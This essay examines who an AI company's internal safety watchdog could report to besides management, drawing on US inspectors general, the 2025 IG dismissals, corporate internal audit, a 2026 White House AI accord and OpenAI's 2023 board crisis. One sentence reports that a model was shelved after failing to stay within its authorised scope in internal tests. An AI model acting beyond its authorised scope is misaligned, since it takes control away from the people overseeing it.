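# Who an AI company's internal safety watchdog could answer to besides its own management

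## Why do inspectors general report both to their agency and to Congress?

An internal watchdog is a unit that checks its own organisation's conduct and is separate from the managers it checks. Banks, listed companies and government departments commonly have one. In the US federal government the main kind is the inspector general (IG), an official placed by law inside an agency to audit its programmes, investigate fraud and misconduct, and recommend corrections. As of July 2026 there were 70 IGs, in bodies ranging from the Department of Defense to the Library of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). An earlier edition (Wilhelm, 2023) counted 74. Three of the four that have gone since were temporary offices that Congress had set up to watch a single issue.

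Unlike an ordinary auditor, an IG has a duty to report to two bodies, one of which does not run the organisation. This is called dual reporting. The first principal is whoever runs the organisation day to day, meaning the head of an agency or, in a company, the chief executive and senior managers. The second principal, which for an IG is Congress, can act on a report when the first will not.

Dual reporting has become interesting outside government because of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company could set up its own watchdog to check how it handles the dangers of its models, and that watchdog would answer to management from the start. But Congress does not oversee a private company the way it oversees a federal agency, and it is not obvious who else could fill that role.

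### A department that policed itself

The modern IG grew out of problems at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). In the spring of 1975 a House subcommittee under L. H. Fountain, a Democrat from North Carolina, began hearings on how HEW dealt with fraud. The department expected to spend $118 billion in fiscal 1976, more than a third of the federal budget. It ran about 300 programmes, but its officials gave congressional committees at least four different totals, from 250 to 320.

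In January 1976, the House Committee on Government Operations published its subcommittee's findings in *Department of Health, Education, and Welfare*. HEW had more than 129,000 full-time employees but only ten investigators in its central investigative unit. By the end of June 1975, the unit's backlog had grown from about four years of work to about ten years. The Department of Agriculture, which spent less than a tenth as much as HEW, had over 200 investigators in its central unit.

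More money would have fixed HEW's staffing but not its reporting lines, which matter more for other organisations. Most of its anti-fraud units reported to the officials who ran the programmes under investigation. The committee traced two consequences. Investigators who found something wrong had a reason to soften their reports, because the reports went to a superior whom they would embarrass. If an honest report went in anyway, the superior had little reason to send it up to the Secretary, or to start a correction that might mean "public laundering of their own dirty linen". Both can happen without anyone being dishonest, whenever a report goes to the person it reflects badly on.

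HEW's central unit was better placed, since the officials above it ran few programmes themselves, but it could not open an investigation without specific approval from the Secretary or Under Secretary. An informal agreement also kept it from investigating the Social Security Administration's programmes, which included six of the department's ten largest. Social Security had eleven trained investigators of its own, who had no significant backlog and took only the cases that other Social Security offices chose to refer to them.

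The committee also concluded that HEW had never told Congress fully and accurately how serious its fraud problem was, or asked for realistic resources to deal with it. Shortly before the findings came out, Congress had funded thirty more investigators whom HEW had not requested. The committee was an interested party because it wanted better information from the departments, but much of its account rests on testimony from HEW's own officials.

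Its immediate recommendation was that the Secretary put HEW's main audit and investigation units under a single official who ran no programmes and reported directly to the Secretary. This would have removed the conflict of interest for programme managers, who supervised their own investigators. The Secretary would still have had a conflict, because a Secretary answers for every programme in the department and bad news about any of them reflects badly on the Secretary.

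The Department of Agriculture had an early inspector general whose office had no basis in statute, so the Secretary could abolish it without anyone else's agreement. *A Brief History of the HHS Office of Inspector General* (Nowolinski 2001) recounts that the department created the position in 1962, after a Texas businessman named Billie Sol Estes had enriched himself through fraudulent dealings with its grain storage programme. The inspector general reported to the Secretary and other departmental officials. Twelve years later, Secretary Earl Butz abolished the office, citing management efficiency.

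### The second line of reporting

In October 1976, Congress gave the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare an inspector general by statute, with a duty to report to Congress as well as to the Secretary. A broader law in 1978 created inspectors general in twelve more departments and agencies. The Senate committee behind that law wrote of "the inherent conflict of interest" that arises when auditors work under the person whose programmes they are checking.

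Agency heads unanimously opposed the 1978 legislation that set up this dual reporting, according to Nowolinski, because they disliked having auditors over whom they had little control. The Justice Department had also objected to an earlier version of the bill in a memorandum, *Inspector General Legislation* (1977), arguing that "divided and possibly inconsistent obligations" to the executive and legislative branches violated the separation of powers. Congress kept the dual obligation in the final law. The U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Act of 1978* (1978) lists as one purpose of each new office keeping both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems and about progress in correcting them.

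Under the U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Act of 1978, as amended* (1978), an inspector general (IG) reports to and works under the general supervision of the agency head, or of the next in rank if the head delegates the task. No other officer of the agency may supervise the IG. Neither the head nor the next in rank may stop the IG from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation, though later law makes exceptions in some agencies for national security. The IG also has a right to the agency's records and to prompt access to its head.

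The second line consists of several separate channels to Congress.

| Channel | Occasion | How it reaches Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Semiannual report | Twice a year, by 30 April and 31 October | Through the agency head, within 30 days |
| Seven-day letter | "Particularly serious or flagrant" problems | Through the agency head, within 7 calendar days |
| Recommendation for corrective action | Whenever the IG makes one | Directly from the IG to the relevant committees |
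| Removal notice | Planned removal or transfer of an IG | From the President or agency head, with written reasons, 30 days beforehand |

The agency head receives both the semiannual report and the seven-day letter before Congress does, and has a short, fixed time to respond. The head may add comments but may not alter the text, and would break the law by keeping either document from Congress.

The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, which now contains the Act, also requires IGs to report obstruction. The semiannual report must describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the IG's independence, including through the budget, and any time the agency resisted oversight or delayed access to information. The IG must also list earlier recommendations that the agency has not carried out. The President's budget must also show Congress what executive-branch IGs originally requested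 next to what the President proposes to give them, so that Congress can see any cut.

Congress's role is weakest in the removal of IGs. The President appoints 35 of the 70 IGs, with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the other 35. For 63 of the 70, whoever wants to remove the IG must give both houses of Congress the reasons a month in advance, but this notice does not let Congress block the removal. President Trump removed 18 IGs early in his second term without giving the notice.

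The reporting requirements produce information, and an IG has little else to work with. The Act does not authorise IGs to take corrective action themselves, and it forbids agencies to give them programmes to run (Congressional Research Service, 2005). That ban is sound, since an official who ran a programme could hardly audit it impartially. An IG can therefore establish that something is badly wrong and tell everyone the law entitles to know, but has no authority to change it. If the agency head does nothing, the outcome depends on what Congress does with the report.

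Reporting to two bodies also makes the watchdog's job harder. In testimony for the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Oversight of Inspector General Act* (1998), the IG of the Department of Health and Human Services, HEW's successor, called the job "a difficult balancing act". An IG should ideally serve the Secretary as a senior adviser on waste and fraud, but must also stay independent enough to criticise the Secretary's programmes. An agency head who expects every confidence to reach a congressional committee will probably tell the IG less. The Act's drafters accepted that loss of candour so that the agency could not keep the watchdog's findings to itself.

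### Internal audit and the place of the board

A company's internal audit department closely resembles an IG. It examines whether the company's controls work and reports what it finds. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) favors AI developers adopting internal audit. It traces the practice to the 1930s and describes it as standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. The department's head, usually called the chief audit executive, proposes what to examine, and the board of directors approves the plan.

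A company's internal auditors normally report to two bodies as well. They answer to management on administrative matters, such as pay, expenses and office space, and to the board on their findings. On an organisation chart this looks like the federal arrangement, with the chief executive in place of the agency head and the board in place of Congress.

There is a good case for reading the chart that way. Directors do not run the company day to day, but they hire the chief executive and can dismiss them. They can also order managers to fix what an auditor has found without first passing a law or winning an election. An auditor who can go straight to the directors has a kind of access that HEW's investigators lacked in 1975.

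A board has authority over a company's managers but is still part of the company. Directors approve the strategy and budget whose effects the auditors examine. The chief executive is often a director, and the board gets much of its information about the business from managers. If a finding leads to lost sales or a lawsuit, the loss falls on the company, whose interests the directors have a duty to serve. Congress, by contrast, is not part of any department that an IG audits, and it lost no money from a scandal at HEW. Gomez and colleagues accurately call internal audit "a management function" that gains its independence by reporting to the board, which also shows how little separates reporting to the board from reporting to management.

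American law offers some evidence on where a board belongs, because some IGs work in federal bodies that have one. Thirty of the 70 IGs serve in smaller entities, including boards and commissions, where the head of the entity appoints the IG. If the head is a board or commission, removing the IG requires written agreement from two-thirds of its members and notice to Congress. The board is therefore the IG's first principal, and Congress remains the second. The Corporation for National and Community Service has both a chief executive and a board. Under the U.S. Code, its IG's reports go to the board no later than the day the chief executive sends them to Congress. The board is an additional reader in this case, and it doesn't replace Congress in either arrangement.

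This precedent should not carry too much weight, because a federal commission may run its agency directly, while company directors typically meet a few times a year and leave management to others. By the definition above, such directors are not the first principal. They are a second principal if they can and will act when managers do not, which depends on whose decision the auditor is questioning.

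Suppose managers at a frontier developer skip a safety test that company policy requires and conceal this from the directors. When internal audit finds out, the board is a real second principal, because it did not make the decision, was deceived, and has the authority to act. Now suppose the managers tell the board about the missing test, and the board votes to release the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch. An audit report criticising the release would then go to the directors who voted for it, just as HEW's programme officials received reports about themselves.

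So a board can serve as a second principal, separate from management, only for what managers do without its approval. At an AI company, the decisions the board has approved may matter most, since managers would be expected to consult it before accepting a known and serious risk. If a watchdog objected to such a decision, both of its reporting lines would lead to people who had already backed it. It would need either directors independent enough to reverse their own board's course or someone else to report to, such as a trust with rights over the company, a shareholder, a regulator, a government testing body or a legislature. Any of them could receive a report, but it is unclear which would act on it.

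## What does Congress bring that makes an inspector general's report matter?

Whether a body acts on a watchdog's report depends on its power (what it can do to managers), interest (what it gains by acting), competence (how much it understands) and independence (whether managers can get rid of it). Congress has received reports from inspectors general for nearly fifty years, and its strengths in that role supply these four tests for anyone who might take its place above a company.

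### The four tests

Congress has the power to penalise an agency's management. It sets the agency's budget and can cut a programme, or attach conditions to its money, after a bad report. Its committees can subpoena documents and make the agency's head answer questions in public. The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees to run the agency. Congress can also take back authority it has delegated or abolish an agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Most findings never lead to any of this, but the possibility of a hearing gives officials a reason to fix problems first.

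Interest means that the second principal gains by acting on bad news. In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), James Madison gave the classic account of why legislators would have this interest. He argued that the people who run each branch of government need "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. The power test covers the means, and the interest test covers the motives. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and he expected officeholders to defend their institution because their own standing depended on it.

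Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described a more everyday motive in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They argued that members of Congress seldom looked for trouble inside agencies because they preferred another method of oversight, which scholars had mistaken for neglect. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative to catch and discourage violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. Legislators prefer the second method because patrols take up their time and mostly find things that no voter minds, while complaints come from people who have already found a problem and will be grateful for help.

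An IG's office patrols the agency, and its report then serves Congress as an alarm that takes up almost none of legislators' time. But McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind alarms raised by constituents with a grievance, and there may be no such constituents when an IG finds a problem. If an audit shows that a department overpays for storage, each taxpayer loses too little to write to a senator about it. A finding that an AI company skipped a safety test would be similar if nobody had yet been harmed. Legislators have more reason to act when a finding involves victims or gives them a way to embarrass an opponent.

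Competence is the ability to understand a report and pursue it. Few members of Congress could audit a hospital payment system, but their committees have professional staff, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit agency that works for Congress, can investigate further. The IGs supply much of the remaining expertise. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) puts their combined workforce at more than 14,000 people, who turn the detail of an agency's work into findings and recommendations that a committee can use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Oversight of Offices of Inspector General* (2021), Congress regularly relies on IGs for expert reviews of complex or controversial topics. Congress still has to recognise which findings matter and know what to ask next, but that takes much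 less skill than producing the findings.

The second principal also has to be able to judge the watchdog, because an office that managers cannot control is hard to correct when it goes wrong. In April 2021, a committee of IGs that reviews allegations against other IGs recommended that President Biden consider disciplining Laura Wertheimer, the IG of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, for misconduct, possibly by removing her. She announced her resignation that June. Also in April, GAO published preliminary findings from a review of the Department of Homeland Security's IG office, which a House committee had requested. A company that shielded its watchdog from management would also need someone to judge the watchdog's conduct and work.

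The second principal is independent if management cannot remove it, cut its resources or bypass it. Congress is clearly independent of an agency head, who cannot dismiss a member of Congress, cut a committee's staff or lawfully withhold an IG's semiannual report. It is less clearly independent of the president, who oversees the agency head and leads a party to which many members of Congress belong.

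### Why a watchdog might keep quiet

A watchdog who finds a problem still has to decide whether to report it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), by the economist Jean Tirole, models that decision with three parties. A principal owns the organisation but cannot see what goes on inside it. An agent does the work and knows how hard it is. A supervisor watches the agent and sometimes obtains proof of what the agent knows. The supervisor can hide that proof but cannot forge it.

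When the work is easy, an agent who passes it off as hard can do less for the same pay. A supervisor who can prove the work is easy could end this, so the agent will pay for the supervisor's silence, up to the amount the agent would lose from disclosure. If the supervisor earns the same salary whether or not they report, even a small bribe will tempt one who cares only about money.

In Tirole's model, the principal can discourage collusion in two ways. The principal can reward the supervisor for disclosure with at least the amount *s* that disclosure would cost the agent, so that the agent cannot afford a bribe large enough to beat the reward. The principal can also reduce *s* by arranging the agent's pay so that the agent gains less from concealment. Both are expensive, so a supervisor who might collude is worth less to the principal than one who never would.

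An agency head is more likely to reward an accommodating inspector general (IG) with favors than with cash. The IG may get documents quickly, a generous budget request and the head's confidence, while a difficult IG may have to fight for all three. Much of any reward for disclosure therefore has to come from Congress. A committee can hold a hearing on the IG's findings, restore money the agency tried to cut and object loudly to reprisals. If nobody reads the reports, professional pride is the IG's only reason to resist what the agency can offer.

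Tirole assumes that the agent and the supervisor can trust each other to keep their bargain. People who expect to work together for years can reach such an understanding without ever discussing it, even if a bargain between two public officials sounds far-fetched. The softened reports at HEW came about in much this way.

### When burying a finding stops paying

Managers who would like to bury a finding have a calculation of their own to make. Burying it fails to pay when

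(chance the watchdog reports) × (chance the second principal acts) × (cost it imposes) > management's gain.

In an invented example, management gains 10 by burying a finding and loses 50 if a second principal acts on the watchdog's report. If the watchdog reports with a probability of 0.8 and the second principal acts on a fraction *a* of reports, management's expected loss is 0.8 × *a* × 50, or 40*a*. This exceeds the gain of 10 only if the second principal acts on more than a quarter of reports.

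In this calculation, a body's power determines the size of the penalty it can impose, and its interest and competence determine the chance that it will act. Its independence keeps management from reducing either. Because the penalty is multiplied by the chance of action, a large value for one cannot make up for a zero in the other. A legislature that could abolish an agency but never acts on a report deters nobody. Even a body that acted on every report would have to impose a penalty of 12.5 to match management's gain.

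The calculation so far treats the watchdog's 0.8 as fixed, but a watchdog also responds to what the second principal does. Reporting harms the watchdog, through lost goodwill or worse, whether or not anyone acts. If this harm is 4 and seeing the problem corrected is worth 10 to the watchdog, reporting is worthwhile only when the second principal acts more than 40% of the time.

Now suppose the second principal acts 30% of the time. That would be enough to deter management if the watchdog always reported, because management would expect to lose 12 in order to gain 10. But the watchdog expects to gain 3 from reporting and lose 4, so it stays quiet, and management's expected loss falls to zero. Real watchdogs differ, and some would report whatever the odds, so across many of them the reporting rate would fall gradually as the second principal acts less often. A passive second principal therefore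 weakens deterrence both by ignoring the reports it gets and by discouraging future ones.

### Oversight by the president's own party

Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that Madison, who wrote before the US had organised national parties, misjudged where politicians' loyalties would lie. Members of Congress now owe much of their success to their party, and they share its fortunes with a president of the same party. Levinson and Pildes concluded that the branches are real rivals when different parties control them, but that this rivalry can nearly disappear when one party controls both.

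The evidence mostly supports the view that Congress investigates the executive branch more when the president's opponents control it. *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008), by Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz, found this pattern in both the number and the intensity of investigations in the decades after the Second World War. David Mayhew's well-known *Divided We Govern* (1991) had found that high-publicity investigations were about as common under unified control as under divided control, but a major scandal may force even a friendly committee to respond. The 2008 study's broader measure is more relevant to an inspector general, most of whose findings never become famous.

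The second reporting line, to Congress, worked as its designers intended in 2019, when the intelligence community's IG brought Congress a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The Democratic-controlled House opened an inquiry and impeached Trump, but the Republican-controlled Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed the IG over this in April 2020. The dismissal is one of several that year listed in *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, a critical account by the advocacy group American Oversight.

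Trump gave little reason for the 2020 removals beyond a "loss of confidence". Congress responded more than two years later, under a different president. Its 2022 amendment required a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" along with the 30 days' notice, according to Law & Crime. The amendment did not help the IGs who had lost their posts, but it gave Congress a clearer rule to enforce the next time.

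### The dismissals of January 2025

The next time was the night of Friday 24 January 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, when 17 IGs received identical two-sentence emails dismissing them because of "changing priorities". They included the IGs of all but two cabinet agencies, according to *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, an Associated Press story published by AM 920 The Answer. Their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, networks and devices. Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons.

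An eighteenth dismissal followed in February, when Paul Martin, the IG for the US Agency for International Development, lost his job the day after his office published a report on the harm done by freezing the agency's funds and dismissing its staff. Eichenthal and colleagues, one of whom is New York State's inspector general, call this retaliation. The White House gave no reason, and the timing makes retaliation plausible. But the report was already public, so dismissing Martin could not suppress it.

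The reasons for the other 17 dismissals are less clear. American Oversight notes that the Defense Department's IG had opened a review of SpaceX and the Agriculture Department's IG had investigated Neuralink. Both companies belonged to Elon Musk, then a close ally of the president. But the dismissals covered nearly every cabinet department, so they are weak evidence that any single inquiry prompted them. Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

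Ronald Reagan dismissed all the serving IGs when he took office in 1981, and reappointed several after Congress objected. Eichenthal and colleagues overlook this when they describe the 2025 mass dismissal as unprecedented. Objections achieved less that year, when Republicans controlled both chambers. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator with a long record of defending IGs, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to the president asking for the missing notice and reasons "immediately". Eight months later they had received no response, according to CBS News. A group of senators also filed a brief in court supporting the dismissed IGs.

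Letters and briefs put very little pressure on a president. The Senate could have applied more, because a president needs its consent to appoint replacements, and it could have refused to consider any until he gave his reasons for the removals. By September 2025 Trump had nominated new IGs for five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one, for the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department's previous IG was still arguing in court that the job was his.

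He was one of eight IGs who sued in February 2025, in a case tracked by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. They argued that their dismissals had no legal effect because the president had given Congress neither notice nor specific reasons. That September, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that if they returned to work, the president could send Congress the proper notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later, and that losing those 30 days was not the kind of irreparable harm that justifies reinstatement. She postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in another case about the president's power to dismiss officials. In July 2026, after that ruling, she set a timetable for the next steps, and the IGs had still won no remedy.

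Her reasoning shows that the notice requirement does little by itself. The law gives Congress a month's warning so that it can make a removal politically difficult. If Congress would not have used the month to do so, an IG who wins in court only delays the removal by a month.

### What the Supreme Court allowed and left open

Reyes was waiting for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission even though the law allowed removal only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss those who exercise it. On the same day the Court upheld similar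 protections for Federal Reserve governors, citing the Fed's distinct history.

The decision did not settle the legal position of IGs. The law governing them never required cause for removal, only notice and reasons. The Court left open how far Congress may regulate the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a superior and hold limited authority. IGs plausibly belong in that group because they work under the agency head's general supervision. The majority was also concerned with agencies that regulate and sue private parties, whereas IGs mostly examine the government itself. But the administration had already argued in the IGs' case that limits on removing them violate the president's constitutional powers, and the Court's broad language helps that argument.

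In a lower court, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department acted unlawfully when it dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, in July 2025. He wrote that the administration was trying to "upend" settled law allowing Congress to regulate the removal of inferior officers, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. The ruling offers the IGs some encouragement but no guarantee, because her case depended on the civil service laws.

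The ruling does make it harder for Congress to give IGs stronger protection. Shortly before it, Eichenthal and colleagues proposed fixed terms for IGs and removal only for cause. A for-cause rule now looks doubtful for IGs whom the president appoints. Roberts wrote that the courts and Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work" (quoted by Ballotpedia). He accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, but said it may not "foist" them on the president (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). GAO already helps Congress in this way. It is safer from the president than an IG is, but it lacks an IG's permanent place inside the department.

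### What IGs still gain from Congress

The second line has a better record than its worst year suggests. The Congressional Research Service found in 2021 that IGs typically worked without direct interference from their agencies, and it credited this partly to their ability to report interference to Congress. IGs had usually stayed in office when administrations changed. The IGs' own council valued the results of their work in fiscal 2024 at about $71.1 billion. Nobody can say how much of that depended on Congress, but IGs would have trouble producing anything like it if agencies routinely ignored them.

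Most findings are nonpartisan. Few members of either chamber would defend a contractor who overbills Medicare or an official who takes bribes, and the agency head may be as keen as Congress to stop them. The worked model suggests that in such cases a second principal, such as Congress, can be useful without acting on every report. The difficulty comes when a finding concerns the president's own priorities, because it also embarrasses members of his party. A company board has the same difficulty with findings about decisions it approved.

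Congress has fallen well short of Madison's standard. It receives findings even when agency managers would rather it didn't, and those managers cannot dismiss it. It can impose serious consequences, and that threat influences how agencies treat ordinary findings. When a finding threatens the people at the top, Congress has acted mainly where the other party held at least one chamber, and it has not kept IGs in their jobs when a president was determined to remove them. A body that did this much for an AI company's watchdog would be a fair substitute for Congress, though anything less would leave the watchdog worse off than an IG.

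A company could give its watchdog more job protection than Congress has ever secured for the IGs a president appoints. Its charter could forbid managers to dismiss the watchdog without the second principal's consent. The ruling in *Slaughter* would not stand in the way, because it rests on powers that the Constitution gives to the president and that a company's chief executive does not have. The charter rule would protect the watchdog only if the second principal were willing to refuse consent.

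## Can independent directors play that part in an AI company?

An independent director is a board member who is not a manager and has no material tie to the company. A committee of such directors is the easiest body for an AI company to set up as a second authority for its watchdog to answer to, because the board already has legal authority over the managers. Six large American technology companies agreed to this arrangement in a September 2026 accord with the White House.

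### An auditor with a line to the board

Schuett pointed out in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that part-time directors depend on managers for information, so a head of research whose career would benefit from a launch could play down the new model's dangers to them. Schuett's remedy is an internal audit team that reports to the board, preferably to its audit committee. If managers refused the auditors a document or an interview, the head of audit could tell the board, which could overrule the managers.

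The company's risk managers would still estimate how dangerous a model is. The auditors would tell the board how far to trust that estimate and warn it if, for instance, the method was flawed. If managers accepted a risk that the head of audit thought unacceptable, the head of audit would raise it with them first and then take it to the board. Schuett also suggested that the audit team could receive complaints from staff, such as an engineer who sees warning signs in a model and whose boss has threatened to fire them for speaking up. Outsiders would review the team's own work every two or three years.

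However, the reporting line ends at the board. In Schuett's design, the head of audit needs permission to show a report to anyone outside the company. If the board ignores a report, the auditor therefore has nowhere else to take it, whereas an inspector general can go to Congress.

Gomez and colleagues compared three ways to staff such a team: using the company's own employees, hiring an outside firm, or appointing an internal head of audit who brings in specialists. Employees know the company and can work with its secrets safely, but those who come from the safety teams may end up auditing controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent, unless it also sells consulting to the company, but it needs access to material that a developer would be reluctant to share. Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit, who can restrict the most sensitive material to employees.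 The choice affects the quality of the reports, but the reports go to the same board in all three designs.

Gomez and colleagues also propose that the auditors examine how well the board oversees dangerous capabilities and how the company decides to release models. Some reports would therefore go to the directors whose conduct they describe.

Schuett conceded that there is little evidence for the benefits of internal audit, and he found no studies of it at AI companies. Research in other industries links it to better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud, but a company can have all of these and still endanger the public. In a survey he cited, 86% of 51 experts agreed that developers of very advanced AI should have an internal audit team, but their agreement doesn't show that such teams work.

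### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The Accord commits each company to four layers of checks. First, the company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it. The fourth layer is "an independent committee of the board of directors", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee receives reports from the teams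 running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and it must "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

This is close to Schuett's design with a permanent outside auditor added. On paper, it gives each company's watchdog a second party to answer to. The companies agreed to it voluntarily. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

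The Accord doesn't define who counts as independent, so a company could decide for itself whether a large investor or an old friend of the founder qualifies for the committee. It doesn't define independence for the outside auditor either, and there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The company may therefore choose and pay the people who assess it.

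The Accord also doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, beyond the general duty to see it fixed. If the committee does nothing, no other body has a duty to step in. The public might never find out, because the companies don't have to publish the audit reports.

At a meeting with the White House on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review the company's compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the company also promised to have an effective committee, the committee would be reviewing its own effectiveness. The timetable also lets managers pick the auditor before the committee has met.

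### Five days at OpenAI

A board appears to have more power over a chief executive than Congress has over an agency head, whom it can remove only by impeachment. But when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, he was reinstated within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors chose their own successors, so neither investors nor staff could vote them out. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders. Sutskever later testified that he had given the outsiders a 52-page memo setting out evidence against Altman.

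On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their public statement said that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with the board, as Caputo recounts in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). The statement gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

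Over the weekend, investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was now in doubt. The directors held out and on Sunday night chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive.

By Monday morning Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

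A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, though it also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors lost because the company could not run without its staff, and Microsoft's offer meant the staff could leave together. Congress is in an easier position because the employees of a federal department cannot all move to a rival department if they object to a hearing.

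The board was partly to blame for the failure, because it surprised the people whose support it needed and then wouldn't explain itself. Directors who could point to a documented audit finding might have kept more of the staff on their side, especially since many had joined the company because they worried about AI's dangers. But employees now have a stronger financial reason to oppose such directors. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so they would lose money from any decision that lowered its value.

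Deterrence weakens if a dismissal might be reversed. In the earlier example, management gained 10 by burying a finding, the watchdog reported with probability 0.8, and the penalty was 50. If the board acts on half of the reports, management's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 50 = 20, which exceeds the gain and deters management. But if only one dismissal in five would survive a revolt by staff and investors, the expected penalty falls from 50 to 10 and management's expected loss falls to 4. Management would then gain by burying the finding, even though the board is as willing to act as before.

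A board has milder options than dismissing the chief executive, and they are less likely to start a revolt. It can delay a release, order more tests or cut an executive's bonus. Under OpenAI's safety rules as Caputo described them in 2024, the board could veto company leaders' decisions about dangerous capabilities. Such a veto may be more useful to a watchdog than the right to dismiss the chief executive, because directors could use it several times without putting the whole company at risk.

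In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, attributed the decision to OpenAI as a company. That doesn't establish that any director took part, since managers can shelve a model themselves. The decision would be good evidence that a board can act as a second principal if directors had overruled managers who wanted to launch, but a decision by managers alone would show only that the first principal sometimes acts well.

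### Why a director would act

A director who forces a company to fix a problem before anyone is hurt gets little of the credit that a member of Congress might, because the audit report is confidential and nobody can prove the harm would have happened. Directors have reputations to protect, and shareholders can sue them over failed oversight, but these incentives mostly become strong only after a disaster.

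Pay can make the problem worse, because American listed companies commonly pay outside directors partly in shares. For example, a director with $1 million in shares would lose $50,000 if delaying a model cut the share price by 5%. OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 held no equity in the company, which may have made it easier for them to act. An AI company could copy this by paying its safety committee members only in cash. That would remove a reason to stay silent without giving them any incentive to raise concerns.

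Who appoints and reappoints directors also matters, because a director who wants another term has to please whoever grants it. At most listed companies, a board committee proposes candidates and shareholders usually approve them without a contest. But at Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, an outside trust elects four of the seven directors, and the company's founders effectively choose the other three.

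The trust's control also exempts Anthropic from the Nasdaq stock exchange's rule that the committee that proposes directors must be independent. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to a Reuters story published by KSL. She doesn't control the trust's choices, but she has a formal part in deciding who sits on the board that oversees her.

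### What two busy directors can understand

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, the kind of body the Accord calls for. In October 2026, Reuters named two members, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell. According to Anthropic, Liddell was previously chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term.

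Both have relevant experience. A drug company has to test dangerous products before selling them and satisfy regulators that the tests were sound. Someone who has run the finances of three large companies will have read many audit reports. But neither man made his career in AI research, and Narasimhan has another very large company to run. A committee of two can also deadlock over a finding.

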